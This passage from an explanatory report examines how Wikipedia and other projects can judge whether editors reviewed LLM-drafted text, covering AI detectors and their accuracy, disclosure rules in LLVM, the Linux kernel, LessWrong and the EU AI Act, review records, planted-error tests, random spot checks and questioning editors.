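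People kept the pasted text in 56% of the edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Paste Check] Report on leading indicators* covers the reasons they gave in the first two weeks. In 54% of published edits where people kept the text, they said they had written it and it wasn't published elsewhere. Among registered users making their first edit, the figure was 69.5%. Nobody checked these answers against the text, and someone who had spent half an hour prompting a chatbot might sincerely believe they had written the result. In 45% of editing sessions, people left at least one of the questions unanswered.

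Pasting is also common. Paste Check appeared in 36% of the edits in which newer editors added content, and another 23% contained at least one paste from a source it ignores. The Foundation estimated that including those sources would have brought the total to a little over half. Many of these people had probably written their text in a word processor, as Joel might. The exemption spares them an unnecessary question, but it also covers model-written text that someone has saved in a document.

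In 2026 the Foundation's engineers began building a version of Paste Check for chatbot text, which recognizes hidden metadata in text copied from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It works only some of the time. One volunteer found that it detected text from Claude and Gemini, but another found that ordinary pasting on a phone didn't trigger it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, the team expects the tool to miss some text but thinks it will still help prompt newcomers and alert patrollers.

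When an AI detector works, it shows that the text came from a chatbot, but not what the person did before posting it. A reviewer could spend an afternoon checking a draft, ask the model to insert the corrections, and copy the final version from the chat window. A chatbot's remark to its user, left in the article, is better evidence that nobody reviewed it, and Wikipedia's deletion criterion G15 lists it as one of the signs.

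Paste Check has to identify the program pasted text came from, and for part of the trial the Foundation logged which exempt programs people had used. This information reveals something about an editor's working habits, but much less than a record of everything they typed would.

### Recordings of the writing process

Some word processors keep earlier versions of a document, and other programs can log every keystroke or record the screen. Such a log or recording could show whether a paragraph grew over an hour or appeared all at once. It could also show Joel deleting "busiest in the county" before he saved the article.

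People can fake these recordings, and genuine ones can mislead. A keystroke log would show no activity for the 90 minutes Joel spends reading the town history on paper, but constant activity if Marta spent that long rewording sentences. A recording of Joel's screen with page 112 open would show that he had found the right page, but not that he had noticed the historian was comparing years rather than bathhouses.

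Someone would also have to watch the recording, and a volunteer who watched a four-hour review at normal speed could have checked the claims in the same time.

This kind of evidence intrudes the most on privacy. A screen recording can include private messages, other open pages and the editor's real name. The rhythm of someone's typing may be distinctive enough to link two accounts. A pseudonymous editor has good reasons to refuse to share such evidence, so other editors shouldn't treat a refusal as a sign of a skipped review.

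### What AI detectors measure

A detector scores a text and flags it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags but lets more model-written text through. Some detectors learn from labeled examples of human and machine writing. Others, called zero-shot detectors, need no such examples and look for statistical patterns, such as how predictable the words are to a language model.

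Wiki Education chose its detector, Pangram, by running years of past student work through it. Work from before late 2022 predated ChatGPT, so any flag on it would almost certainly have been false. According to Wiki Education, Ross reported "zero hits" at the September 2026 panel. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Mississippi, working with Ross, repeated the test on student edits going back to 2015. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram, given no information about dates, classified all of the edits as human-written.

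This is strong evidence that Pangram seldom flags ordinary human prose. But if a detector flags none of *n* human-written texts, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, or 0.3% for 1,000 texts. Students who now read chatbots' answers every day may also write a little more like chatbots than students did in 2015.

Pangram was less accurate on text that wasn't ordinary prose. In the second half of 2025 it produced 1,406 alerts on the work of Wiki Education's participants, but only 314 were in live articles. Most of the alerts came from early exercises, and some of these were false alarms about bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education stopped sending alert emails for those exercises and began removing formatting from the text before checking it. Small corrections made with the writing assistant Grammarly never triggered an alert, but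 its more advanced features did.

Testing a detector on old student work doesn't measure how much model-written text it misses. Based on earlier trends, Wiki Education expected about 25% of its participants that fall to add such text to articles, but Pangram flagged only 5%. The training and warning emails may have discouraged people, or some participants may have used tools that disguise model-written text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. Lebleu doesn't know whether the drop in flagged Wikipedia articles in early 2026 came from new rules or from newer models that Pangram couldn't yet recognize.

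### Detectors on real editing tasks

Researchers often test detectors on text from simple prompts such as "Write an article about machine learning." Wikipedia editors may instead give a model sources and ask for one paragraph, or ask it to summarize an existing article. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on such tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, using text from six models.

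Four ready-made detectors each classified more than 93% of texts correctly when the model had written a Wikipedia article for a given title. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers also trained two detectors on examples of each task and compared them with seven statistical detectors, whose thresholds they tuned for each task. The table gives average accuracy in English. The range covers the averages for two groups of statistical detectors.

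| Editing task | Statistical detectors | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first paragraph of a section | 54–63% | 87% |
| Continue a paragraph that a human began | 51–55% | 85% |
| Summarize an article for its opening section | 58–65% | 91% |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 52–57% | 64% |
| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 56–62% | 80% |

Training detectors helped, but the benefit didn't carry over well from simple prompts to realistic ones. A detector trained on text from simple prompts got at most 73.3% of the English editing texts right. It relied on superficial signs, such as the symbols that mark section headings. A detector trained on the editing tasks averaged 89.7% across both kinds of text. An earlier version of the benchmark, *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), had similar results, with trained detectors averaging 78% and zero-shot ones 58%.

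These results don't contradict Wiki Education's, because Pangram wasn't among the 12 detectors and the test on old student work measured only false flags. The benchmark left out translation and used models such as GPT-4o that are now well out of date. But it suggests that a detector will find whole articles pasted from a chatbot more easily than model-written text that an editor has guided closely or mixed with their own.

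### What a flag says about review

Even an accurate flag can show only where a text came from. Suppose 150 of 1,000 new pages are model-drafted. A detector catches 90% of them, or 135, and wrongly flags 1% of the 850 human-written pages, or 8.5 on average. Of the 143.5 flagged pages, 94% are model-drafted, so the detector's flags are usually correct.

Suppose that editors properly reviewed half of the model-drafted pages, and that the detector flags reviewed and unreviewed drafts equally often. Then 67.5 of the flagged pages, or 47%, are unreviewed model text, so a volunteer who treated every flag as proof of neglect would be wrong more than half the time.

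A better detector would barely change this, as the next table shows. The third detector catches 75% of model-drafted pages and wrongly flags 25% of other pages.

| Detector | Pages flagged | Share that are model-drafted | Share that are unreviewed model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 150 | 100% | 50% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 143.5 | 94% | 47% |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 25% | 325 | 35% | 17% |

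The flag still helps reviewers decide which pages to check first. In this example, 7.5% of all pages are unreviewed model text, so a page flagged by the second detector is about six times as likely as the average page to need attention.

What a detector's flag reveals depends much more on the share of drafts that editors review than on the last few points of the detector's accuracy. If editors reviewed only one draft in ten, about 85% of the second detector's flags would fall on unreviewed model text. Wiki Education's audit suggests that review was uncommon among its flagged articles, since in most of them nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Experienced editors might review far more of their drafts, in which case a flag would be weaker evidence that they had skipped review.

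The assumption that a detector catches reviewed and unreviewed drafts equally often may also be wrong, because it will miss more reviewed drafts if reviewers rewrite a lot. If it catches 95% of unreviewed drafts but only half of reviewed ones, unreviewed model text would make up about 61% of flagged pages. But the detector might also miss a draft that someone reworded without opening a source.

Wiki Education checks its participants' practice pages as well as their articles, and sends the text to Pangram almost as soon as they save it. Those pages are already public, so the checks expose little that was private, but a false flag can reach the professor who grades the student. Checking drafts before writers save them to Wikipedia would be more intrusive, because it would give a company text that the writer might never publish.

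Wiki Education doesn't treat a flag as proof that a model wrote the text. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source passage behind each claim. If the participant does so, the text can return. Wiki Education can insist on an answer because participants are enrolled in its programs. Volunteers who ask the same of a pseudonymous stranger may never get a reply.

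## What disclosures and review records prove

When Wiki Education asks a participant to quote the passage behind a claim, other people can check the quotation. Most projects ask for less. Joel could disclose the tool he used by writing "drafted with an LLM" in his edit summary, the short note an editor attaches to a save. He could add "checked against all sources" to state that he had reviewed the draft. Or he could post his notes on the 17 claims about the Alder Street Baths, so that anyone with the town history could turn to page 112 and see whether he was right.

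Marta could truthfully disclose that she used the tool, and she might sincerely say that she had reviewed the draft, but she would have no notes to post.

### Edit summaries and review marks

Wikipedia's information page on large language models advises editors to mention in the edit summary any model they used to generate or modify text. Editors can safely disclose that a model corrected their commas, since the March 2026 guideline allows this. But disclosing that a model generated a paragraph makes its removal more likely, and other editors can't tell from a blank summary whether a model was used.

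A disclosure can still help a patroller decide what to look for, such as real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. But it doesn't help the patroller tell Joel from Marta, because both would write the same disclosure.

When a patroller on English Wikipedia marks a new article as reviewed, the log shows who did it and when, but not whether they opened a source. The mark means only that the page met the patrol's minimal standards.

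German Wikipedia applies a similar mark to individual versions of a page. An experienced editor "sights" a version after finding no obvious vandalism in it. Readers without an account normally see the latest sighted version. Sighting doesn't certify that the facts are correct. When an editor with sighting rights changes a page whose latest version is already sighted, the software sights the new version automatically, so the mark doesn't always mean that a second person has looked at it.

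OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for internet routers, considered a disclosure rule for its wiki. The draft policy in *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?* would prohibit AI-generated content "without human oversight" and have contributors put "[AI-Generated]" in their edit comments. It didn't define oversight. The draft included a disclosure that its points came from a ChatGPT summary of "the Wikipedia policy" on AI-generated content, but the Wikipedia page it linked to was only a proposal. Readers could tell from the disclosure that a model had been involved, but they had to follow the link to find the mistake.

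In *RFC*, Brown (2025) asked the project's members whether the draft needed a formal vote. In a reply to *RFC*, Knaack (2025) doubted that OpenWrt needed rules specifically for AI, because most such rules should apply to all content. It isn't clear whether the project adopted the draft. In *Policy for AI Coding Assistants*, Mehrtens (April 2026) wrote that he thought OpenWrt had no policy on AI tools for code, and proposed using the Linux kernel's.

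### What software projects ask for

Software projects have an advantage over Wikipedia because a maintainer usually reviews a contribution before it becomes part of the project. The maintainer can wait to accept it until the contributor has answered their questions.

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review the output before they ask anyone else to. They must also label contributions that contain substantial amounts of generated content and be able to answer questions about their work. The project's policy strongly recommends that they write the description of each change themselves, including its motivation and any open questions.

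LLVM's policy addresses the same imbalance of effort that Wikipedia's patrollers complain about. Under the policy, a contribution is "extractive" if it takes more of the maintainers' time than it is worth. A maintainer who suspects a violation can paste a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the change, without having to prove that nobody reviewed the code. If the contributor doesn't make the change worth reviewing, moderators can lock the conversation.

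One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether a change to a compiler preserves the meaning of the code it compiles. The proof is useful even if the contributor is careless, because it doesn't depend on their word. Most facts in an encyclopedia have no equivalent, and the closest thing is a quotation from the source, which a person still has to compare with the claim.

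Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must review all AI-generated code they submit and take full responsibility for it, according to the project's *AI Coding Assistants* document. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A separate line, "Assisted-by: LLM", discloses the tool, but neither line describes what the person checked.

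The disclosure used to include the model's name and version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, had this removed in July 2026 because he thought it provided little useful information and gave AI companies free advertising. In a longer version of the proposal, he wrote that he would prefer to drop disclosure altogether because most people outside the core group of contributors "will just not disclose their usage of AI", though he gave no figures. He conceded that a short label could help reviewers decide which changes to examine more carefully.

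The kernel developer Sasha Levin agreed to write down the community's position on the rule but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

The kernel's instructions for reporting bugs call for better evidence. Someone who uses an AI assistant to find a nontrivial bug should have it try to create a "reproducer", a test that triggers the bug. They must also state what they couldn't build or test. A maintainer can run the reproducer to check the bug without relying on the reporter's word.

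### LessWrong's minutes and labels

LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, tried to specify how much work a human should do. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required established users to vouch for everything they posted, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and spend at least one minute on every 50 words. It barred first-time writers from using any AI text.

At that rate, the minimum review time for a 500-word article is ten minutes, while checking its claims takes about four hours. The minimum was meant to allow for several readings and significant edits, so Marta could meet it without opening a source. Only the verification rule would have required her to open one, and a moderator couldn't see whether she had followed either rule.

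LessWrong has since replaced the rule. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put model-written text in a visibly distinct block that names the model, even if a human has edited it. Text that a human wrote and a model substantially revised goes in the block too. Software rejects posts whose unlabeled text scores too high on an AI detector.

In the discussion below the announcement, Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who dictates his drafts and has a model turn them into posts, objected that readers would take the label to mean "slop which you should ignore". He said that if he had been required to label his earlier posts, he would have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. Instead of a label, he suggested a statement that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself.

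A moderator replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly. He said many new users made such statements about poor generated posts, and established users made the same mistake less often but "still too frequently". The moderators thought Nanda's posts were fine, and the detector scored them zero. The moderators offered to check posts individually for authors who wanted to skip the label. The moderator's claim about how often users make this mistake is an impression rather than a measurement, but he had read many of these statements alongside the posts they described.

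### When European law accepts human review

European Union law, by contrast, lets human review remove the need for a label. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose the use of AI unless the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

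The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require reviewers with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count, so Marta's two readings wouldn't either. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

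The documentation requirements are much lighter. A first draft of the accompanying code of practice would have required publishers to keep logs naming the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, requires two things:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
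- an overview of the measures and staff that the publisher devotes to review

Publishers who sign the code don't have to document individual reviews, so they can follow it and have no evidence that anyone checked a particular article. News organizations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance.

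The duty probably doesn't reach most Wikipedia volunteers. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, and the European Commission applies this exemption even to fake images and videos that individuals make and share on social media in a personal capacity. A website that only distributes text generated by its users doesn't have to label it, which should cover the Wikimedia Foundation. Both conclusions are inferences from general rules, and a court could rule differently on a public encyclopedia.

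Paid editors are in a different position because the guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. The guidelines also cover organizations outside the EU that knowingly publish AI output for readers in the EU. OKA might have to label a new translation about an election unless it met both conditions of the exemption. xAI might have to label new Grokipedia articles on politics or public health, since a check by Grok isn't human review.

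Wikipedia would find it hard to adopt the EU's test. Under that test, whoever holds editorial responsibility must bear legal responsibility for the publication and make their contact details public, and Joel edits under a pseudonym.

### A record for one claim

Joel can offer something more useful than his legal name. This is what he might post on the talk page about the claim that the baths were the busiest in the county:

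| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft wording | "By 1910 they drew more than 80,000 visitors a year, which made them the busiest in the county." |
| Source | Town history, p. 112, library copy |
| Supporting passage | "More than 80,000 people used the baths in 1910, their busiest year." |
| Decision | Changed: the figure is for 1910 alone, and the author compares years, not bathhouses |
| Published wording | "In 1910, their busiest year, the baths drew more than 80,000 visitors." |
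| Reviewer | Joel, 14 November 2026 |

Another editor who has the book can check this entry in a few minutes. The first line also records a correction that would never appear in the edit history, although nobody else can confirm what the draft originally contained.

A list of claims can't show what the article leaves out. Joel could add the searches he made, including the one in the newspaper archive that revealed the arts centre's closure in 2019. Someone else could then repeat them or notice an obvious place he hadn't looked.

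If each entry takes a minute to write, the record for a 60-claim article adds an hour to the checking. Joel already takes notes as he works, so he might need less time. The record reveals much less about him than a screen recording would, because it contains only what he read and what he decided.

### Generated records and penalties for honesty

Marta could ask a model to produce the same table in seconds. If the sources are online, the model might find the right passages, and every entry could be correct even if Marta had read none of them. Such a record is good evidence that the source supports the claim, which is enough for someone who cares only about accuracy, but it isn't evidence that Marta reviewed anything. If the source is a library book the model can't read, the model may invent the passage, and anyone with the book can discover that.

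Answers to questions have a similar weakness, because Marta can paste the question into a chatbot. LLVM's policy discourages contributors from passing maintainers' feedback to a model. Wikipedia's editors may strike or hide talk-page comments that a model obviously generated, but they have to recognize such comments first.

Disclosure also works badly if it leads to punishment. As an invented example, suppose 100 people each save a model-written draft, and half of them have reviewed the text properly. If 80% of the careful editors disclose the model and only 20% of the careless ones do, removing every disclosed draft would eliminate 40 of the 50 reviewed drafts and only 10 of the 50 unreviewed ones. The careful editors would soon stop disclosing. A community that objects to model-written text even when it has been properly reviewed would accept the loss of those 40 drafts.

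Even without a penalty, people might not disclose that they used AI. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, so a contributor who discloses it risks little more than closer review, but Brauner believes most people outside the core group don't disclose it.

People who use pseudonymous accounts face limited consequences for what they say. A company that falsely claims editorial review under the EU's rules can face a fine. Wikipedia's administrators can block a newcomer, but that person can open another account.

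### Why a specific record is harder to fake

Supporters of review records can reply that the records don't need to make lying impossible. A vague statement such as "checked against all sources" is hard to disprove, because a reviewer who did check can still miss an error. An invented quotation is much harder to excuse. Other editors should still ask the reviewer about a discrepancy before making an accusation, since page numbers can differ between editions of a book.

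A false record can get Marta into trouble even when the article is correct, as her bridge article was. In the earlier estimate, a purely self-interested editor would check a draft only if the penalty felt more than 20 times as bad as doing the check, partly because half of drafts had no error to expose. If inventing a passage is itself an offense, the editor can be penalized whether or not the draft contains an error. With the same one-in-ten chance of exposure, the penalty then has to feel only 10 times as bad as the check.

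Specific records should also raise the chance that a false record is exposed, because a volunteer can test a few entries without repeating the whole review. If others exposed three in ten false records, the penalty needed to deter someone from skipping a 90-minute check would have to feel worse than losing five hours, instead of 30 hours. This estimate ignores the time it takes to write an honest record and assumes that the model can't retrieve the right passages.

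The threat still does little to deter someone who plans to abandon the account. But a volunteer who finds an invented passage on page 112 has a specific reason to distrust the rest of the article, without having to read all its sources.

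## Testing reviewers with planted errors, spot checks and questions

Other editors can check Marta's reviewing even if she posts no review record for a volunteer to test. They can give her a draft with known mistakes and count how many she finds, check a random sample of claims in an article she has published, or ask her questions about that article.

### Planted errors at the airport

Many airports test their baggage screeners on the job with planted threats. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the software shows whether it planted one. Real bombs are so rare that without planted ones an airport would have little idea how well its screeners spot them.

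In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, to find out how many images a screener has to see before the score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. On average, it took 125 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for someone, took 214 images, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

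In a more realistic test, the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners with higher scores on the planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners overall did better on the planted images, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners can then learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. Someone planting errors in an encyclopedia draft could cause the same problem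 by inventing a source with an absurd title.

The airport's scores also left out false alarms. A screener who reported every bag would have found every planted bomb, just as a reviewer who deleted every claim in a draft would remove every planted error. A test for reviewers therefore also has to count the correct claims they delete.

### Questions with known answers

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in "gold questions", whose answers they already know. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) describes how paid workers judged 2,310 references from Wikipedia's sister database, 385 in each of six languages. The researchers used 45 of the references in each language as gold questions. Workers also had to pass a short language test before starting, to screen out people who couldn't read the references.

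*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, which should look like the rest of the work and have certain answers. With a small pool, workers see the same questions again and can warn one another, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of items a worker labels. By that rule, someone who checks 400 claims should get 20.

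Some parts of a review have definite answers that are easy to find, such as whether page 112 compares the Alder Street Baths with others in the county. But two good editors can disagree about how much space the baths' closure deserves. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes a similar problem with translation, where several answers may be acceptable and only an expert can write the answer key. A planted-error test will therefore measure claim checking much better than judgment about emphasis.

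### How many errors to plant

Suppose a draft contains five planted errors and a reviewer has to find at least four to pass. If the reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding each one, the chance of passing is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors passes about 74% of the time, and one who finds 40% passes about 9% of the time.

So a pass is fairly good evidence that a reviewer is good, but more than a quarter of good reviewers fail. Letting everyone try again with a new draft would raise the good reviewer's chance of passing to 93% and the poor one's to 17%. A longer test works better. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 13, the good reviewer passes 97% of the time and the poor one 2%.

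Twenty is far fewer than the airport's 125 because these two invented reviewers differ so much, while the screeners were trained professionals whose scores varied much less. Distinguishing an editor who finds 80% of errors from one who finds 75% would take hundreds of planted errors.

Even the 20-error test needs a draft of 100 claims if one claim in five is false, and checking them at four minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. Few volunteers would do that to qualify for more checking. Some might have a program do the test for them. The volunteer-built citation checker that detects about 70% of bad citations would pass the five-error test 53% of the time if all the sources were online.

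### Keeping planted errors out of live articles

The philosopher P. D. Magnus has tested Wikipedia by planting errors in it. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists false claims that he added to articles in late 2007, including one that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poetry as "Christian Bellows". Magnus marked that claim, and others on the list, "Not fixed". He later repeated the study and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023).

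The experiments produced useful measurements, but they put people at risk who hadn't agreed to take part. A reader could have repeated the claim about Russell's poetry in an essay. Wikipedia's project page *Do not create hoaxes* warns that false medical information could injure or kill someone, and that cleaning up hoaxes takes volunteers away from useful work. It suggests looking for existing errors, checking how long they have lasted, and correcting them. Planting errors is riskier now than in 2007 because chatbots pick up new edits quickly, and correcting the article doesn't correct the answers they have already given.

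A closed draft area would avoid this harm. A coordinator could take a draft, supply copies of its sources, and plant errors of the kinds that cleanup volunteers have seen in real articles, such as citing a real book that doesn't support the sentence. Reviewers would take part voluntarily, knowing that the draft contained errors. Afterwards the coordinator would show them what they had missed and delete the page.

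The area would have to be separate from Wikipedia's ordinary draft space, which anyone can read. The public edit history there would also let participants find the errors by comparing versions.

Unlike airport screeners, participants would know when they were being tested. A screener never knows which bag contains a planted bomb, so the score reflects how carefully they look on an ordinary day. An editor in a closed draft area probably checks more carefully than usual. Marta might find 16 of 20 errors there and still publish her next article after only reading it twice.

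### Checking a random sample of claims

In a spot check, a volunteer numbers the claims in a published article, picks some at random, and compares each with its source. If a share *r* of the claims would fail verification, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Share of claims that fail | Chance that a sample of 10 finds a failure | Chance that a sample of 22 finds a failure |
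|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 36% |
| 10% | 65% | 90% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that the article has many more claims than the sample. In a 60-claim article with six bad claims, a sample of ten finds at least one bad claim 68% of the time, slightly more than the formula gives.

If a volunteer spends two hours checking 30 claims and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about one in 20 samples of 30 claims would contain no failures.

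A single failed claim doesn't prove much either. In articles like the biographies that Walden and colleagues checked, where about 30% of claims failed, a sample of ten claims would nearly always contain at least one failure.

A very small sample can identify the worst articles, like those in which Wiki Education found that nearly every cited sentence failed. Suppose 90% of the claims in such an article fail, and a volunteer checks five at random. There is a 92% chance that at least four of them fail, compared with 3% in an article where 30% of the claims fail. The check takes 20 minutes and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model wrote the text.

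The sample has to be random, which can be inconvenient. A volunteer who draws a claim that cites a library book will be tempted to swap it for one that cites a web page. If they do, the result applies only to claims with online sources. It would be more honest to record the claim as unchecked and ask the editor for the passage.

A spot check measures the accuracy of the text, so it can't show whether the reviewer or the model deserves the credit. Marta's bridge article would pass a spot check of any size, although she never opened a source. Passing will also become weaker evidence of review as models improve. Suppose 10% of the claims in a model's drafts are wrong, and Joel removes four-fifths of the wrong claims while Marta removes none. A sample of ten claims would find an error in 18% of his articles and 65% of hers. If a newer model gets only 2% of its claims wrong, those figures fall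 to 4% and 18%. The articles are more accurate, but most of Marta's now pass even though she still removes no errors.

### Asking the editor

Volunteers can also ask Joel why he chose the town history, what page 112 says about 1910, and what he left out of the article. The last question is especially useful because a spot check covers only what the article contains. Joel could explain that he dropped the claim about home bathrooms because the book gave no cause for the fall in attendance.

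The best-known evidence on whether people remember text they wrote with a model comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a small study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the study, 54 people wrote short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from it, compared with two in each of the other groups.

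The difference shrank once people expected the question. According to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, four ChatGPT users failed to give a correct quotation after the second essay and six after the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. This suggests that expecting a question can make people pay more attention to their text, though it may just lead them to memorize a sentence.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study needed about 159 participants. They also doubted that reciting a sentence shows understanding. Kosmyna's team had asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the results. Scientific American reported in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that Kosmyna herself warned against reading too much into the study. The quotation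 test is a poor model for Wikipedia anyway, because Joel doesn't need to remember his sentences if he can find the source passages that support them.

A larger experiment shows how an honest editor could fail a question. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they recognized 97.6% of the solutions they had produced entirely alone and 87.9% of those where they had used the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence.

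They were much worse at remembering where an idea had come from. They were right 92.4% of the time when they had worked alone throughout, but only 37.7% of the time when the idea had come from the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves. An editor who wrongly says "that part was mine" may therefore be sincere. Questions about the source's content are fairer, because the editor can look up the answer.

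### What universities learned from questioning students

Universities have more experience with questioning people about their own work. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos built an examination of this kind for a course at New York University. Their paper *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes students who submitted thoughtful, well-written project analyses but couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

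Sometimes a person understands work that a model probably wrote. In *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), an AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted for a course that allowed AI assistance. It asked each student three questions about specific lines of their code, making later questions harder or easier depending on the answers. One student's code showed strong signs of machine generation, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another couldn't explain a command in their program, said they hadn't written that line, and scored 69.

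Across the course, students' examination scores were almost unrelated to the quality of their code. If the same is true of articles, we can't infer much from the quality of a text about whether its editor understands it. But the scores did rise with students' overall grades, so the examination may partly measure skill at taking examinations. Sarne and colleagues didn't compare the scores with those of human examiners. They also cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs worked struggled to explain them, so a poor answer is weak evidence that a model did the work.

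Wikipedia could afford to copy the examination, since model fees averaged at most $1.37 per sitting, but the need for supervision would prevent it. Students typed their answers in a recorded room, whereas Marta would answer on a talk page with a chatbot open in another window. A model can generate an explanation of why a source is reliable, a summary of it, and a suggestion for something the article omits. LLVM discourages its contributors from using a model this way, but it can't monitor them while they write their answers.

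A live conversation makes it harder to get answers from an AI but doesn't prevent it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos examined 73 students by voice and had them record themselves on webcam, but concluded that they couldn't fully prevent students from getting answers from a second AI. In their surveys, 83% of respondents in the first group and 63% in the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. One student said the difficulty was in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The researcher in Jakarta would have the same problem, and a recording of her voice could identify her.

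Written questions are still worth asking if volunteers check the answers against the sources. Joel should be free to take a few days to answer and to use his notes. If Marta starts reading only after someone asks, her answer doesn't show that she reviewed the article before publishing it, but the article still gets some review.

### Choosing between the tests

| | Planted errors | Spot check | Questions |
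|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether someone can find errors when tested | Whether sources support the published text | Whether someone can explain the text now, perhaps with a model's help |
| Cost | Hours to prepare and hours to take | About 40 minutes for ten claims | Minutes to ask, longer to check the answers |
| Fairness to newcomers | Reasonable with practice first, but short tests fail many good reviewers | Good if volunteers sample experienced editors too | Poor under time pressure or in a second language |
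| Privacy | Creates a performance score for an account | Uses only public text | Little intrusion in writing, much more by voice or video |
| Fit with pseudonymous volunteers | Poor, because another person or a model could take the test | Good, because it needs no cooperation | Mixed, because the editor may not answer |

Spot checks suit Wikipedia best as a first step because volunteers can do them without the editor's help and apply them equally to new and experienced editors. Planted errors are more useful for training, where participants want to know what they missed and have no reason to cheat. Questions are most useful once a volunteer has found a specific problem to ask about.

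### A scheme that starts with sampling

A project that accepts reviewed drafts could combine the tests as follows. The thresholds are only illustrative.

1. Volunteers check five random claims in each of an editor's first three drafts, and afterwards in one draft out of every five. If no more than one claim fails, they correct it and move on.
2. If two or more fail, they check ten random claims in another of the editor's drafts. They also ask about the failures, since the cause may be as innocent as page numbers from a different edition.
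3. If at least half of those ten fail, the editor's next drafts must wait for a second reviewer and come with a record of the supporting passages. The editor can practice on planted errors in the closed area.
4. Three satisfactory drafts return the editor to the first step. If the drafts keep failing, the editor loses permission to use a model but can still edit without one.

Many airports in Europe similarly require screeners who score too low on planted images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues.

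The next table shows how often checking one sampled draft would lead to the second and third steps for its editor. It assumes that the editor's other drafts are of the same quality and that no failure has an innocent explanation.

| Share of claims that fail | Editor reaches step 2 | Editor reaches step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 47% | 7% |
| 90% | Nearly always | Nearly always |

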